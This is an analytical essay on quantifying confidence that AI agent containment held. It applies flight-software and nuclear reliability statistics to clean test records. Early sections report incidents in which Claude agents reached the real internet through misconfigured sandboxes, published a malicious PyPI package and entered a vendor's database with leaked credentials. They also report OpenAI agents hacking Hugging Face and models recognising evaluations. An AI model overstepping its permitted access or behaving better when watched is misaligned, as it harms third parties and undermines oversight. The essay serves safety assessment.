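# Quantifying confidence that an AI containment failure did not occur

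## What it means to claim that no containment failure occurred

In AI safety, containment means the barriers that limit what an AI system can reach or affect. These barriers can be technical, such as a test computer with no network connection, or procedural, such as a rule that an engineer checks the computer's settings before a test starts. Both matter most for AI agents, models that act through software tools with little or no human help. Agents write and run programs, log in to other machines and try another route when one fails. Developers and outside testers run them in closed environments, often on tasks that would be illegal elsewhere, such as breaking into a server. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside those environments.

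An organisation can still review its tests and state that nothing got out. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It promised a more detailed update soon, but no entry title announces one in METR's *Updates*, which runs to 5 November 2026, or its *Notes*, which runs to 16 November. In September Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and added that a wider scan of its records "found no other cases of similar or worse severity". The wording is becoming common. Irregular, a company that assesses the security capabilities of AI models, also reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it has no evidence that anyone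 breached a customer's systems.

METR's and Anthropic's statements are negative containment claims, meaning claims either that no containment failure happened in a stated set of runs or that the chance of one is below a stated level. A run is one session in which an AI system works on a task, and a transcript is the record of a run.

Both statements are narrower than they may sound. METR's covers only the hacking of third parties, not an agent straying into METR's own systems, and Anthropic's does not rule out milder incidents. METR's "no evidence" also describes only what METR knows, and an organisation that had never looked could truthfully write the same thing. The strength of METR's claim therefore depends on its scan, but METR did not say how many runs it scanned or how.

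### What counts as a containment failure

A containment failure occurs when an AI system reaches or affects something its barriers should have kept it from, whether it broke a barrier or found one open.

In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude reached the internet through a path that a misconfiguration had left open. Each incident took place during a security exercise in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and the instructions stated that it had no internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real security vendor's database. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra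 and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a case that looks more deliberate, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days.

The definition of a containment failure does not depend on who was at fault, so it includes cases where the model went through a path the operator had left open by mistake. The vendor whose database the model entered suffers the same intrusion either way. If only broken barriers counted, the worst set-ups would have the best records, because a test environment with no barriers could never have a containment failure. Incidents involving an open path can also reveal something about the model. In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, but after a longer study it concluded that the models had also tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the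 real internet.

A gap in containment that nothing passes through is a fault but not yet a containment failure. METR found such a gap in May 2026, though the threat came from human hackers rather than an AI system under test. A bug in its public transcript viewer let outsiders query unpublished evaluation data, some of it from sensitive models. Hackers who were probing METR's systems at the time touched the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported it, and METR called the episode a near-miss. A record that lists only failures would omit this episode, although it is highly relevant to what could happen next time.

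*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) puts these distinctions into a formal model. It describes a sandbox, or closed test environment, by eight components, including the system under test, the boundary around it, the monitoring, the preserved evidence and the residual risk, which is whatever crosses the boundary outward despite the controls. It concludes that a claim based on a sandbox needs a description of the set-up as well as a record of what happened in it. In its example, a robot test has a complete log of contact forces but is missing a calibration file, so the log cannot support a claim that the contact was safe. Anthropic's exercises had a similar gap. The instructions in the transcript misdescribed the set-up, so a reader who trusted them would have mistaken the real internet for a simulation.

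### The record, the rate and the forecast

Suppose a laboratory completes 50 runs without a containment failure. It could make a record claim, that no failure happened in these 50 runs; a rate claim, that the chance of a failure per run is below 1 in 1,000; or a forecast, that no failure will happen in the next 500 runs. People easily confuse these claims because the same clean record seems to support all three.

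Suppose the true chance of a failure is 1 in 100 per run, and runs are independent. The chance of 50 runs without a failure is then 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so the record claim is true in about six out of ten laboratories like this one. The rate claim is false in all of them, by a factor of more than ten. The forecast is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of 500 further runs without a failure is less than 1 in 100.

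A true rate claim does not rescue the forecast either. If the chance per run were 1 in 2,000, comfortably below the claimed level, a failure would still turn up somewhere in the next 500 runs about one time in five. The more runs a forecast covers, the smaller the chance per run has to be. (How small a chance a given number of clean runs can establish is a separate calculation, and it set the limits of testing for flight software.)

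METR and Anthropic made record claims, but someone deciding whether to let the next model run in the same environment needs a rate or a forecast. Getting from a record to either one requires further assumptions, and the first problematic one is independence. One of Anthropic's four incidents consisted of four runs of the same evaluation that all attacked the same target, and a single outside partner had built the evaluations behind all four incidents. In engineering, a common cause is a single fault or circumstance that makes several runs or safeguards fail together. Common causes distort clean records too. If a thousand runs succeed on one correctly configured network, they provide good evidence about that network but very little about the next one someone configures.

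Reliability engineers who study systems that must almost never fail usually count demands rather than runs. A demand is an occasion when the system has to work. For example, a nuclear reactor's shutdown system sits idle for years until an abnormal pressure or temperature requires it to act. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand. A pfd of 1 in 1,000 means one failure in a thousand demands on average, provided the demands resemble those the system will actually meet. Failure-free operation is a period or a number of demands in which nobody observed a failure.

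A demand on an AI system's barrier occurs when the system does something the barrier has to stop. Many runs contain no demands. For example, an agent that spends ten hours sorting a spreadsheet and never tries to access the network places no demand on the network barrier. Even a million such runs without a failure would not measure that barrier's probability of failure on demand (pfd).

### Three ways to get a clean record

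The record may contain no failures because failures really are rare. In that case, the barriers work and the models seldom try to get past them.

Failures may also have occurred without anyone noticing. In March 2026, METR was again targeted by human attackers, one of whom stole an API key, a credential that lets a program use an AI company's models. The attacker spent about $600,000 worth of METR's credits over three weeks before METR recognised that the extra usage was not one of its own evaluations. Staff were used to very heavy usage and to strange error messages, most of which meant nothing. The internal dashboard did not show all users the data on requests that the provider had refused for exceeding its limits. Nobody was paying for the credits, so no bill arrived. METR published the account itself, and these oversights do not make it careless by the standards of the field. But the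 event was large and METR monitors AI systems professionally, so organisations with less practice could plausibly miss smaller events. Anthropic's first scan missed the fourth incident because it did not cover one set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

The conditions may also never have tested the barrier. Before the incidents, Anthropic's pre-release tests had not included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution inside the permitted scope, so passing them did not show how the models would behave in the kind of situation that later mattered. The models' ability to recognise tests may widen this gap. In work listed among METR's notes for November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents examine 19 evaluations of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 of capability. Recent models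 were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like bait. Recognising a test need not change a model's behaviour, but if a model does behave better when it recognises one, a clean test record reflects different demands on the barriers from those they will face elsewhere.

Missed failures make the record claim false. Untested barriers don't affect its truth, but they remove its apparent support for the rate claim and the forecast.

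### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

A search that finds nothing is more reassuring the more likely it was to detect a containment failure if one had occurred. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, quantifies this.

Suppose that, before any search, an assessor believes 20 out of 100 test programmes contain a containment failure. For any one programme, the assessor's prior, the probability of a failure before taking the evidence into account, is 20%. An investigator then searches the transcripts of all 100 programmes, finding three out of every four failures and raising no false alarms. The search therefore finds 15 failures and misses 5, which leaves 85 programmes with a clean result, 80 without a failure and 5 with one. For a programme with a clean result, the posterior, the probability of a failure after taking the evidence into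 account, is 5 out of 85, or about 6%.

The share of real failures that a search finds is its sensitivity. With the same 20 failures, the result depends on it as follows.

| Failures found | Failures missed | Clean results | Chance of a failure behind a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 5 of 20 | 15 | 95 | 16% |
| 15 of 20 | 5 | 85 | 6% |
| 19 of 20 | 1 | 81 | 1% |

A search that cannot detect a failure leaves the assessor's estimate at the initial 20%. A clean result is evidence that no failure occurred whenever it is more likely without a failure than with one, but it is strong evidence only if the search would rarely have missed a failure. Sensitivity is the share of records the search covers multiplied by the share of failures it recognises in those records. A search that covers 90% of the records and recognises five out of six failures in them has a sensitivity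 of 75%. METR published neither figure for its initial scan, so a reader cannot place the August statement in the table.

The prior also matters. If the assessor had expected failures in 60 of the 100 programmes, a search that finds three in four failures would have missed 15, and a programme with a clean result would still have had a 15 in 55 chance, or 27%, of having had a failure. By the autumn of 2026, a very low prior was hard to defend for anyone who ran security exercises with capable agents. Irregular wrote of many recent incidents related to internet access during testing at multiple organisations.

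Confidence here applies to a claim about the system, not to the system itself. When an engineer is 95% confident that a pfd is below 1 in 1,000, the claim is that the pfd is below that level, and the 95% describes how well the evidence supports it. For a Bayesian, the 95% is the posterior probability that the claim is true. In classical statistics, it is a property of the method, meaning that if the pfd were 1 in 1,000 or worse, evidence this favourable would turn up at most 5% of the time.

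If no run placed a demand on the barrier, even a flawless search of the runs would settle only the record claim and would not change the rate claim from its prior. The assessor then needs harder tests or a structural argument, which is a reason to expect no failure based on how the system is built. Anthropic offers a structural argument in hindsight. It believes that a working separation from the internet, which the exercises were supposed to have, would have prevented all four incidents. That is very likely right, but the same argument was available before the exercises began, and it failed because the environments were connected to the internet when people believed they were not. A structural argument can support a much stronger claim than any feasible number of clean runs, as long as somebody has checked that the system matches its description.

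Engineers were combining clean records with structural arguments long before AI agents existed. Flight software, a reactor protection system, two-channel shutdown systems, verified software and driverless cars show how much confidence each kind of evidence can justify and where it becomes insufficient. Anthropic's search of its transcripts, the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how well those methods apply when the contained system can itself look for gaps in the barrier.

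## Flight software and the limits of testing

Aviation regulators require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines this as a failure that nobody expects to happen during the operational life of all airplanes of one type, and sets the rate at about one per billion flight hours or less. Two 1993 papers concluded that no feasible amount of testing can show that software meets such a figure. Their arithmetic applies to any claim that rests on a record without failures.

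### Where one in a billion came from

The figure of one per billion hours goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. It concluded that all of a new aircraft's systems together should cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours. Checking this would have meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred system failures that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion hours. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) acknowledged in *System Design and Analysis*, the European counterpart of the FAA's text, that the number one hundred was arbitrary.

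A rate of one failure per billion hours is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which raises the overall risk.

But regulators did not apply the number to software. The JAA considered it infeasible to assess how many errors remain in a program after development and testing, so it referred manufacturers to separate standards on how to develop and check software. In Littlewood and Strigini's paraphrase, the software standards demanded a very low failure probability, but nobody could prove it, which led to "some other, insufficient method of certification". The British authority certified the Airbus A320, which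 depends on digital flight controls, although the authority's head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitted that it could not fully verify the software. *Design for Validation*, a paper on building systems that engineers can rigorously check, quotes his admission.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

Software can be given a failure probability because nobody knows in advance which inputs will cause a failure or when they will occur. This uncertainty remains even though programs do not wear out, and a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) use probability to describe the uncertainty in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*.

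Suppose a system has a pfd of p, so the chance that it handles one demand correctly is 1 − p. If demands are independent, the chance that it handles n demands in a row is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence that the pfd is below p, that chance must be no more than 5%. The shortest test that achieves this satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the tester needs about 3/p clean demands for 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, ln(0.01) is about −4.6, so the tester needs about 4.6/p clean demands.

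For a pfd of 1 in 1,000, this comes to about 3,000 clean demands at 95% confidence and 4,600 at 99% (Bishop and colleagues give 4,602). Conversely, n clean demands support an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence. The laboratory with 50 clean runs in the earlier example can therefore be 95% confident only that its chance of a containment failure is below 6% per run. To support its claim of less than 1 in 1,000, it would need sixty times as many clean runs.

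Flight control software works continuously, so engineers measure its failures per hour instead of per demand. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Setting that chance to 1% gives t = 4.6/λ for 99% confidence. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, the test would have to run for 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years. Even 95% confidence would take about 340,000 years.

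Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the other 1993 paper, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers should expect to wait over 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They noted that testers of such expensive systems can rarely afford more than ten copies.

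Running tests faster than real time shortens testing for some systems. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's waiting time falls to 1.3 years. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is almost no idle time between inputs to skip. They also warned that systems with less frequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that checking whether an output is correct can take longer than producing it.

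Testers can fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement, but reaching the flight target this way can take impractically long. In data that Butler and Finelli took from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining faults are rarely triggered. Littlewood and Strigini cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

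### What a clean record predicts

The zero-failure bound limits the failure rate, but passengers care more about whether the system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayes' rule to answer that question. They assumed an observer who knows almost nothing and so treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible.

After t clean hours, the observer weights each possible rate by the chance that it would have produced them, e^(−λt). The weights must add up to one, which makes the posterior density t·e^(−λt). If the rate is λ, the chance of surviving a further s hours is e^(−λs). Averaging this over the posterior gives

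∫₀^∞ e^(−λs) · t·e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s).

When s equals t, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another 10,000 hours is 9%, and another million, about 0.1%. To have even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failing, an observer must first see it run that long without failing.

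This is consistent with the rule of three. The same posterior gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/t, but a rate just under that limit would produce almost three failures, on average, in the next t hours. An observer can therefore be confident in the limit and still expect failures. For the laboratory with 50 clean runs, the formula gives about a 9% chance that the next 500 runs will also be clean.

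The flat prior assumes more ignorance than anyone really has. It treats a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as being as likely as one between zero and one. Littlewood and Strigini conceded that it was unrealistic and tried a family of more informative priors. They asked what an engineer would need to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system had an even chance of surviving a million. In one of their examples, the engineer must give it a 46% chance before the test begins. The test adds only four percentage points, so almost all the confidence comes from the prior.

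Such a prior would need evidence of its own. A developer might point out that its methods have always produced sufficiently reliable software. But if an assessor starts out ignorant of how often the methods succeed, n successes in n projects give the next project a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even after ten successes, there is a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. They found that combining a good development history with a long clean test justified more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. (Later work on conservative priors, which the next case introduces, asks how little an assessor needs to assume.)

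### Why several versions do not solve the problem

Engineers guard against hardware breakdowns by duplicating parts. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. With three versions, the system gives a wrong answer only if at least two fail on the same input. If each version fails with probability p, independently of the others, any pair fails together with probability p². There are three pairs, so the system fails with probability about 3p².

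Butler and Finelli calculated this for versions that each fail on one input in a million. If the versions fail independently, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion, or roughly once per hundred million hours at one input per second. Testing a single version to one in a million is feasible, so assuming independence seems to let a modest test support a claim of extremely high reliability. Without independence, the same test results are compatible with any system failure probability from zero to about 1% per hour.

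Measuring how often the versions fail together would take as much testing as before. The system can't be more reliable than its worst pair of versions, so testers would have to show that each pair fails together less often than the whole system is allowed to fail.

A long test without failures can even mislead testers. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version of the software fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. If they took this as proof that the versions fail independently, they would estimate a system failure rate more than 300 times lower than the true one.

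Experiments have found that independently written versions of a program do fail together. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar reflections show an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs. Six versions never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, but on some inputs eight versions failed at once.

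Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents. Agents from five vendors produced 69 versions from the same specification, 23 in each of three programming languages. Twenty-one versions failed the acceptance test, and the agents had no chance to repair them. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post comparing the two studies, gives the number of inputs on which two or more versions failed, alongside the number expected if the versions failed independently.

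| Who wrote the versions | Predicted joint failures | Observed joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| Students, in Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Coding agents, in Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Coding agents, in Python | 57 | 424 |
| Coding agents, in Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' versions failed less often overall, but their joint failures were about 70 times the predicted number in Pascal and Rust, compared with 10 times for the students' versions. Using agents from different vendors evidently did not make their mistakes independent. A developer who relies on one AI model to catch another's errors should therefore measure how often both fail on the same case.

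Some inputs are harder than others, and Littlewood and Strigini cited a proof that this alone, without any copying, makes separately written versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and never on the easy ones. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, both fail on a hundredth of the hard inputs, which is one in 10,000 of all inputs.

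Littlewood and Strigini still read the experiments as showing that several versions are more reliable than one, though by much less than independence implies. Butler and Finelli added that such experiments can never show that versions of extremely reliable software fail independently. If versions almost never fail, an experiment of practical length produces no joint failures, whether or not the versions are independent.

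### What the calculation assumes

The zero-failure bound is mathematically exact, but it applies to a real system only under certain assumptions. One is that the tests resemble real use, with each kind of demand appearing as often as it will in operation. If 1% of real demands are of a kind the tests never include, the software might fail on all of them, and its pfd would then be at least 1 in 100 even after a million tests without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same program can be much less reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no method for converting a result from one environment to another.

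The calculation also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, a system with a pfd of p appears to fail at a rate of p/2, and they need twice as many apparently clean demands for the same confidence. Knight and Leveson judged correctness by comparing each program's output with that of a trusted 28th version. They acknowledged that a fault shared by all 28 would have gone unnoticed. In their study this could only have hidden further joint failures, but in an acceptance test it would make the software look better than it is. (The chance of missing a failure becomes the central problem in Anthropic's search of its transcripts.)

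Demands must also be independent. Suppose 4,600 agent runs consist of 46 batches of 100, and every run in a batch uses the same network configuration. If the configuration alone determines whether containment holds, there have been only 46 trials. At 99% confidence, 46 trials support a failure probability below about 10% per configuration, whereas 4,600 independent runs would support one below about 1 in 1,000 per run.

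Finally, the system and its failure probability must stay the same throughout. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider a constant, independent chance of failure an acceptable approximation in many practical cases, though they accept that it may not strictly hold. A repair violates the assumption more clearly, and fixing one fault can introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain high confidence in a repaired program except another long run without failure. This problem is routine for driverless cars, whose software changes while they accumulate miles.

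Doubt about these assumptions limits confidence. Suppose a test would give 99% confidence if the assumptions held, and the assessor is 90% sure that they do. If the test provides no evidence about the system when the assumptions fail, the assessor can rely on only 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%. More failure-free demands can raise the 99%, but the total cannot exceed 90%. Faster computers have made this limit more important. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that engineers could now easily simulate very long tests, and that the main doubt had shifted to whether the simulation and the program that checks its results were trustworthy.

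### What good service can show

An engineer might reply that much critical software has worked extremely well, even if statistics can't prove its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that such software exists. The Bell telephone switches in the United States, which ran complex software, reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The FAA also appeals to experience. It has kept the numerical values derived for Concorde because aircraft designed under its combination of fail-safe design, numerical analysis and engineering judgement have been acceptably safe in service.

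This reply shows that very reliable software is possible, but not that anyone had good grounds for predicting a particular product's reliability before it entered service. A claim can turn out to be true even if the evidence for it was weak, and a list of famous successes omits the products whose developers were equally confident and wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if the best methods did achieve the target, nobody would know until the product had been in use for a very long time.

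Even decades of flight without a failure may be too little to show that a system fails no more than once per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft might fly about 100 million hours in 30 years. If the critical system never failed in that time, the rule of three would support an upper limit of three failures per 100 million hours, which is thirty times the required rate. The JAA was even firmer about single faults that could destroy an aircraft, writing that service experience without such a fault "may be extensive, but it can never be enough".

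A failure is far more informative than failure-free operation. If the true rate were one per billion hours, the chance of a failure within the first million hours would be only 1 in 1,000, so one early failure would cast serious doubt on the claimed rate. The FAA accordingly does not accept a calculated figure below one in a billion if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur.

Good performance in service can also strengthen the case for the next product built by the same methods, provided someone records how the earlier products performed. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini called the lack of such records an important missed opportunity. Engineers were not even collecting data on how often a property they had "proved" later turned out to be false.

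Some engineers concluded from this that nobody should put numbers on software reliability. Others cited the 1993 argument to defend the existing standards, saying regulators were right not to ask for proof that was infeasible. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both conclusions, because a dispute about which practices make software safer is a dispute about how often it will fail. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. The arithmetic supports this position, since testing 4,600 representative demands is manageable but testing for 4.6 billion hours is not.

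Designers can avoid the problem by building the wider system so that no single piece of software has to be almost perfect. Littlewood and Strigini cited British nuclear guidelines that let nobody assume a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. Supporting that figure at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 demands without a failure.

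## A reactor protection system and conservative priors

A reactor protection system shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. It rarely has to act, so it can be much less reliable than flight software must be. For the Sizewell B power station in England, engineers debated a probability of failure on demand (pfd) between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Testers can run the 4,600 to 46,000 failure-free demands needed to support such figures, but it is harder to decide what an assessor may believe before the tests begin.

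### The claim at Sizewell B

Sizewell B has a primary protection system that runs on software and a simpler secondary system that does not. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a parliamentary answer from 1991, the regulator would not consent to the use of the software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The public was also worried, and by January 1993 officials had replied to about 300 pre-printed postcards about the software (Hansard, 1993).

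Bishop and colleagues described what happened next. The software was supposed to have a pfd of 1 in 10,000 or better, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. Engineers then reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could claim more for the secondary system. The regulators accepted the weaker figure on the strength of the development process and an extensive analysis of the code. Only after the reactor had its licence did testers run a large number of realistic demands, and the results supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence. (Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, give 1 in 10,000 as the target for the secondary system and 1 in 1,000 for the software, which matches where the review ended up.)

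Nobody stated how confident they were in either number, or how confident the regulator needed to be. A government study group later discussed a rule that confidence should be as high as reasonably practicable, to match the existing British rule for risk, but by 2011 nobody had adopted it. Testing did become more common. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* quotes a 2017 plan by the energy company EDF to run 50,000 tests on the final protection software for Hinkley Point C, aiming for 99% confidence. If the software passes every test, the results support a pfd just below 1 in 10,000 at that confidence level.

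### How a convenient prior adds optimism

An assessor needs a prior to turn clean tests into a probability that the claim is true. A full prior gives a probability to every possible range of the pfd. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, considered specifying one impractical because there is little past data on safety-critical software. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, wrote that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A software assessor sees few products and rarely learns their true pfd.

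The usual solution is to pick a mathematically convenient prior distribution. People who claim to know nothing about the pfd often pick the uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It looks pessimistic because it implies an average pfd of one half.

Suppose an assessor gives the software a 50% chance of being fault-free, meaning that no fault could ever make it fail in its intended use, and spreads the other 50% uniformly over pfds from 0 to 1. After only 100 clean demands, Bayes' rule gives a 99% probability that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. The zero-failure bound would require about 4,600 clean demands for 99% confidence.

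The extra confidence comes from the shape of the uniform prior, which puts 99.9% of its weight on pfds above 1 in 1,000 and half of it on pfds above one half. Systems that bad fail almost at once, so a few demands without a failure rule out nearly all the faulty systems the assessor had imagined. The prior gives very little weight to systems with a pfd of around 1 in 500, though the assessor had no reason to think they were rare. Such a system would usually pass 100 tests and still be unacceptable.

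### The worst case that the evidence allows

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, avoids this by using only the prior beliefs that an assessor can defend. Many full priors are consistent with those beliefs, and CBI uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Suppose the only prior belief an assessor can justify is a probability q that the system is fault-free. The assessor wants to claim that the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most y, and the system then handles n independent demands without failing. A fault-free system always does this, so it contributes q to the total probability of a clean record. The remaining 1 − q covers systems with some pfd p above zero, which pass all n demands with probability (1 − p)^n.

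If p is at or below y, the claim is true, so putting any of the remaining probability there would help the assessor. The worst case therefore puts all of it above y. The further above y it goes, the more likely the tests are to expose the fault, so the most damaging place is just above y, where the claim is false but the system is as likely as possible to pass. The probability that the claim is true, given n clean demands, is then at least

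q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − y)^n).

For y = 0.001 and n = 4,600, (1 − y)^n is about 0.01. With q = 0.5, the result is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 99%. With q = 0.1, it is about 92%. The table shows how the starting belief affects how much testing a claim of 1 in 1,000 needs.

| Prior probability of no faults | Confidence after 1,000 clean demands | Confidence after 4,600 | Clean demands needed for 99% |
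|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 99.9% | 2,400 |
| 50% | 73% | 99% | 4,600 |
| 10% | 23% | 92% | 6,800 |
| 1% | 3% | 50% | 9,200 |

An assessor who starts with q at 10% instead of 50% needs about 50% more demands, so a moderate error in q is tolerable. But if q is zero, because the assessor can't defend any belief in fault-freeness or in some pfd better than y, the worst case gives no confidence in the claim however long the tests run.

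After 4,600 clean demands, classical confidence in the claim is 99%. The table also shows that, under worst-case assumptions, the probability that the claim is true reaches 99% at that point only for someone who initially gave the system at least a 50% chance of being fault-free.

### From confidence in a claim to a chance of failure

A safety case for a whole plant needs a single number for the protection system's probability of failure on demand (pfd). At Sizewell B, part of the reasoning was roughly that, because experts were fairly confident the pfd was below 1 in 10,000, a claim of 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true. Bishop and colleagues examined whether this kind of reasoning is ever valid.

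Suppose an assessor has a doubt x that the pfd is below y, and so a confidence of 1 − x. In the worst case, the pfd is exactly y if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

Because the doubt, x, enters the sum directly, the chance of failure that can be claimed is never smaller than x. Someone who is 99% sure that the pfd is below 1 in 100,000 can conclude only that the chance of failure is below about 1 in 100. To justify using a pfd of 1 in 1,000 because they believed it was below 1 in 10,000, the Sizewell experts would have needed to be 99.91% confident in that belief. They could not even agree that they were confident enough to make the claim.

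Bishop and colleagues considered this result too conservative to be useful by itself. It improves quickly as the system handles demands without failure, because a system that always fails could not handle even one. As the failure-free record grows, the worst-case pfd for the doubtful part moves from 1 towards y. The table gives some of their results for an assessor who is 90% confident that the pfd is at most 1 in 2,000. The results depend on how much of that 90% is a belief that the system has no faults.

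| Belief in no faults | Before testing | After 100 clean demands | After 1,000 clean demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 50% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 5,400 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 26,000 |

If the assessor has some belief that the system has no faults, the chance of failure falls towards zero as the system handles more demands without failing. Otherwise it never falls below 1 in 2,000, because the assessor hasn't said how far below that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) might be.

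These figures are average chances of failure and are easy to confuse with confidence in a bound. After 100 demands without a failure, an assessor may calculate a low average chance of failure but still seriously doubt that the pfd meets the claim. The two quantities also have different worst-case priors. A prior that is cautious for one can be optimistic for the other, so the assessor has to repeat the calculation for each kind of claim.

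In a newer system, doubt about the claimed reliability can account for most of the risk. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) gives the example of an assessor who is 99% confident in a claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) of one in a billion, and sure that the pfd is no worse than 1 in 1,000 if the claim is wrong. The chance of an accident on the first demand could then be as high as 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Claiming one in a trillion with the same confidence would barely change that figure.

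### What fault-freeness predicts

Confidence that a system is fault-free is especially useful for forecasts. To have a 90% chance of no failures in 10,000 demands, a system needs a pfd of about 1 in 100,000. A 90% probability that the system is fault-free gives the same assurance for any number of demands, because a system without faults never fails.

Strigini and Povyakalo combined such a belief with a clean record. Suppose a system has worked for some period and has to work for another of the same length. Let u be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first period. The probability that the second will also be clean is

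(q + (1 − q)u²) / (q + (1 − q)u).

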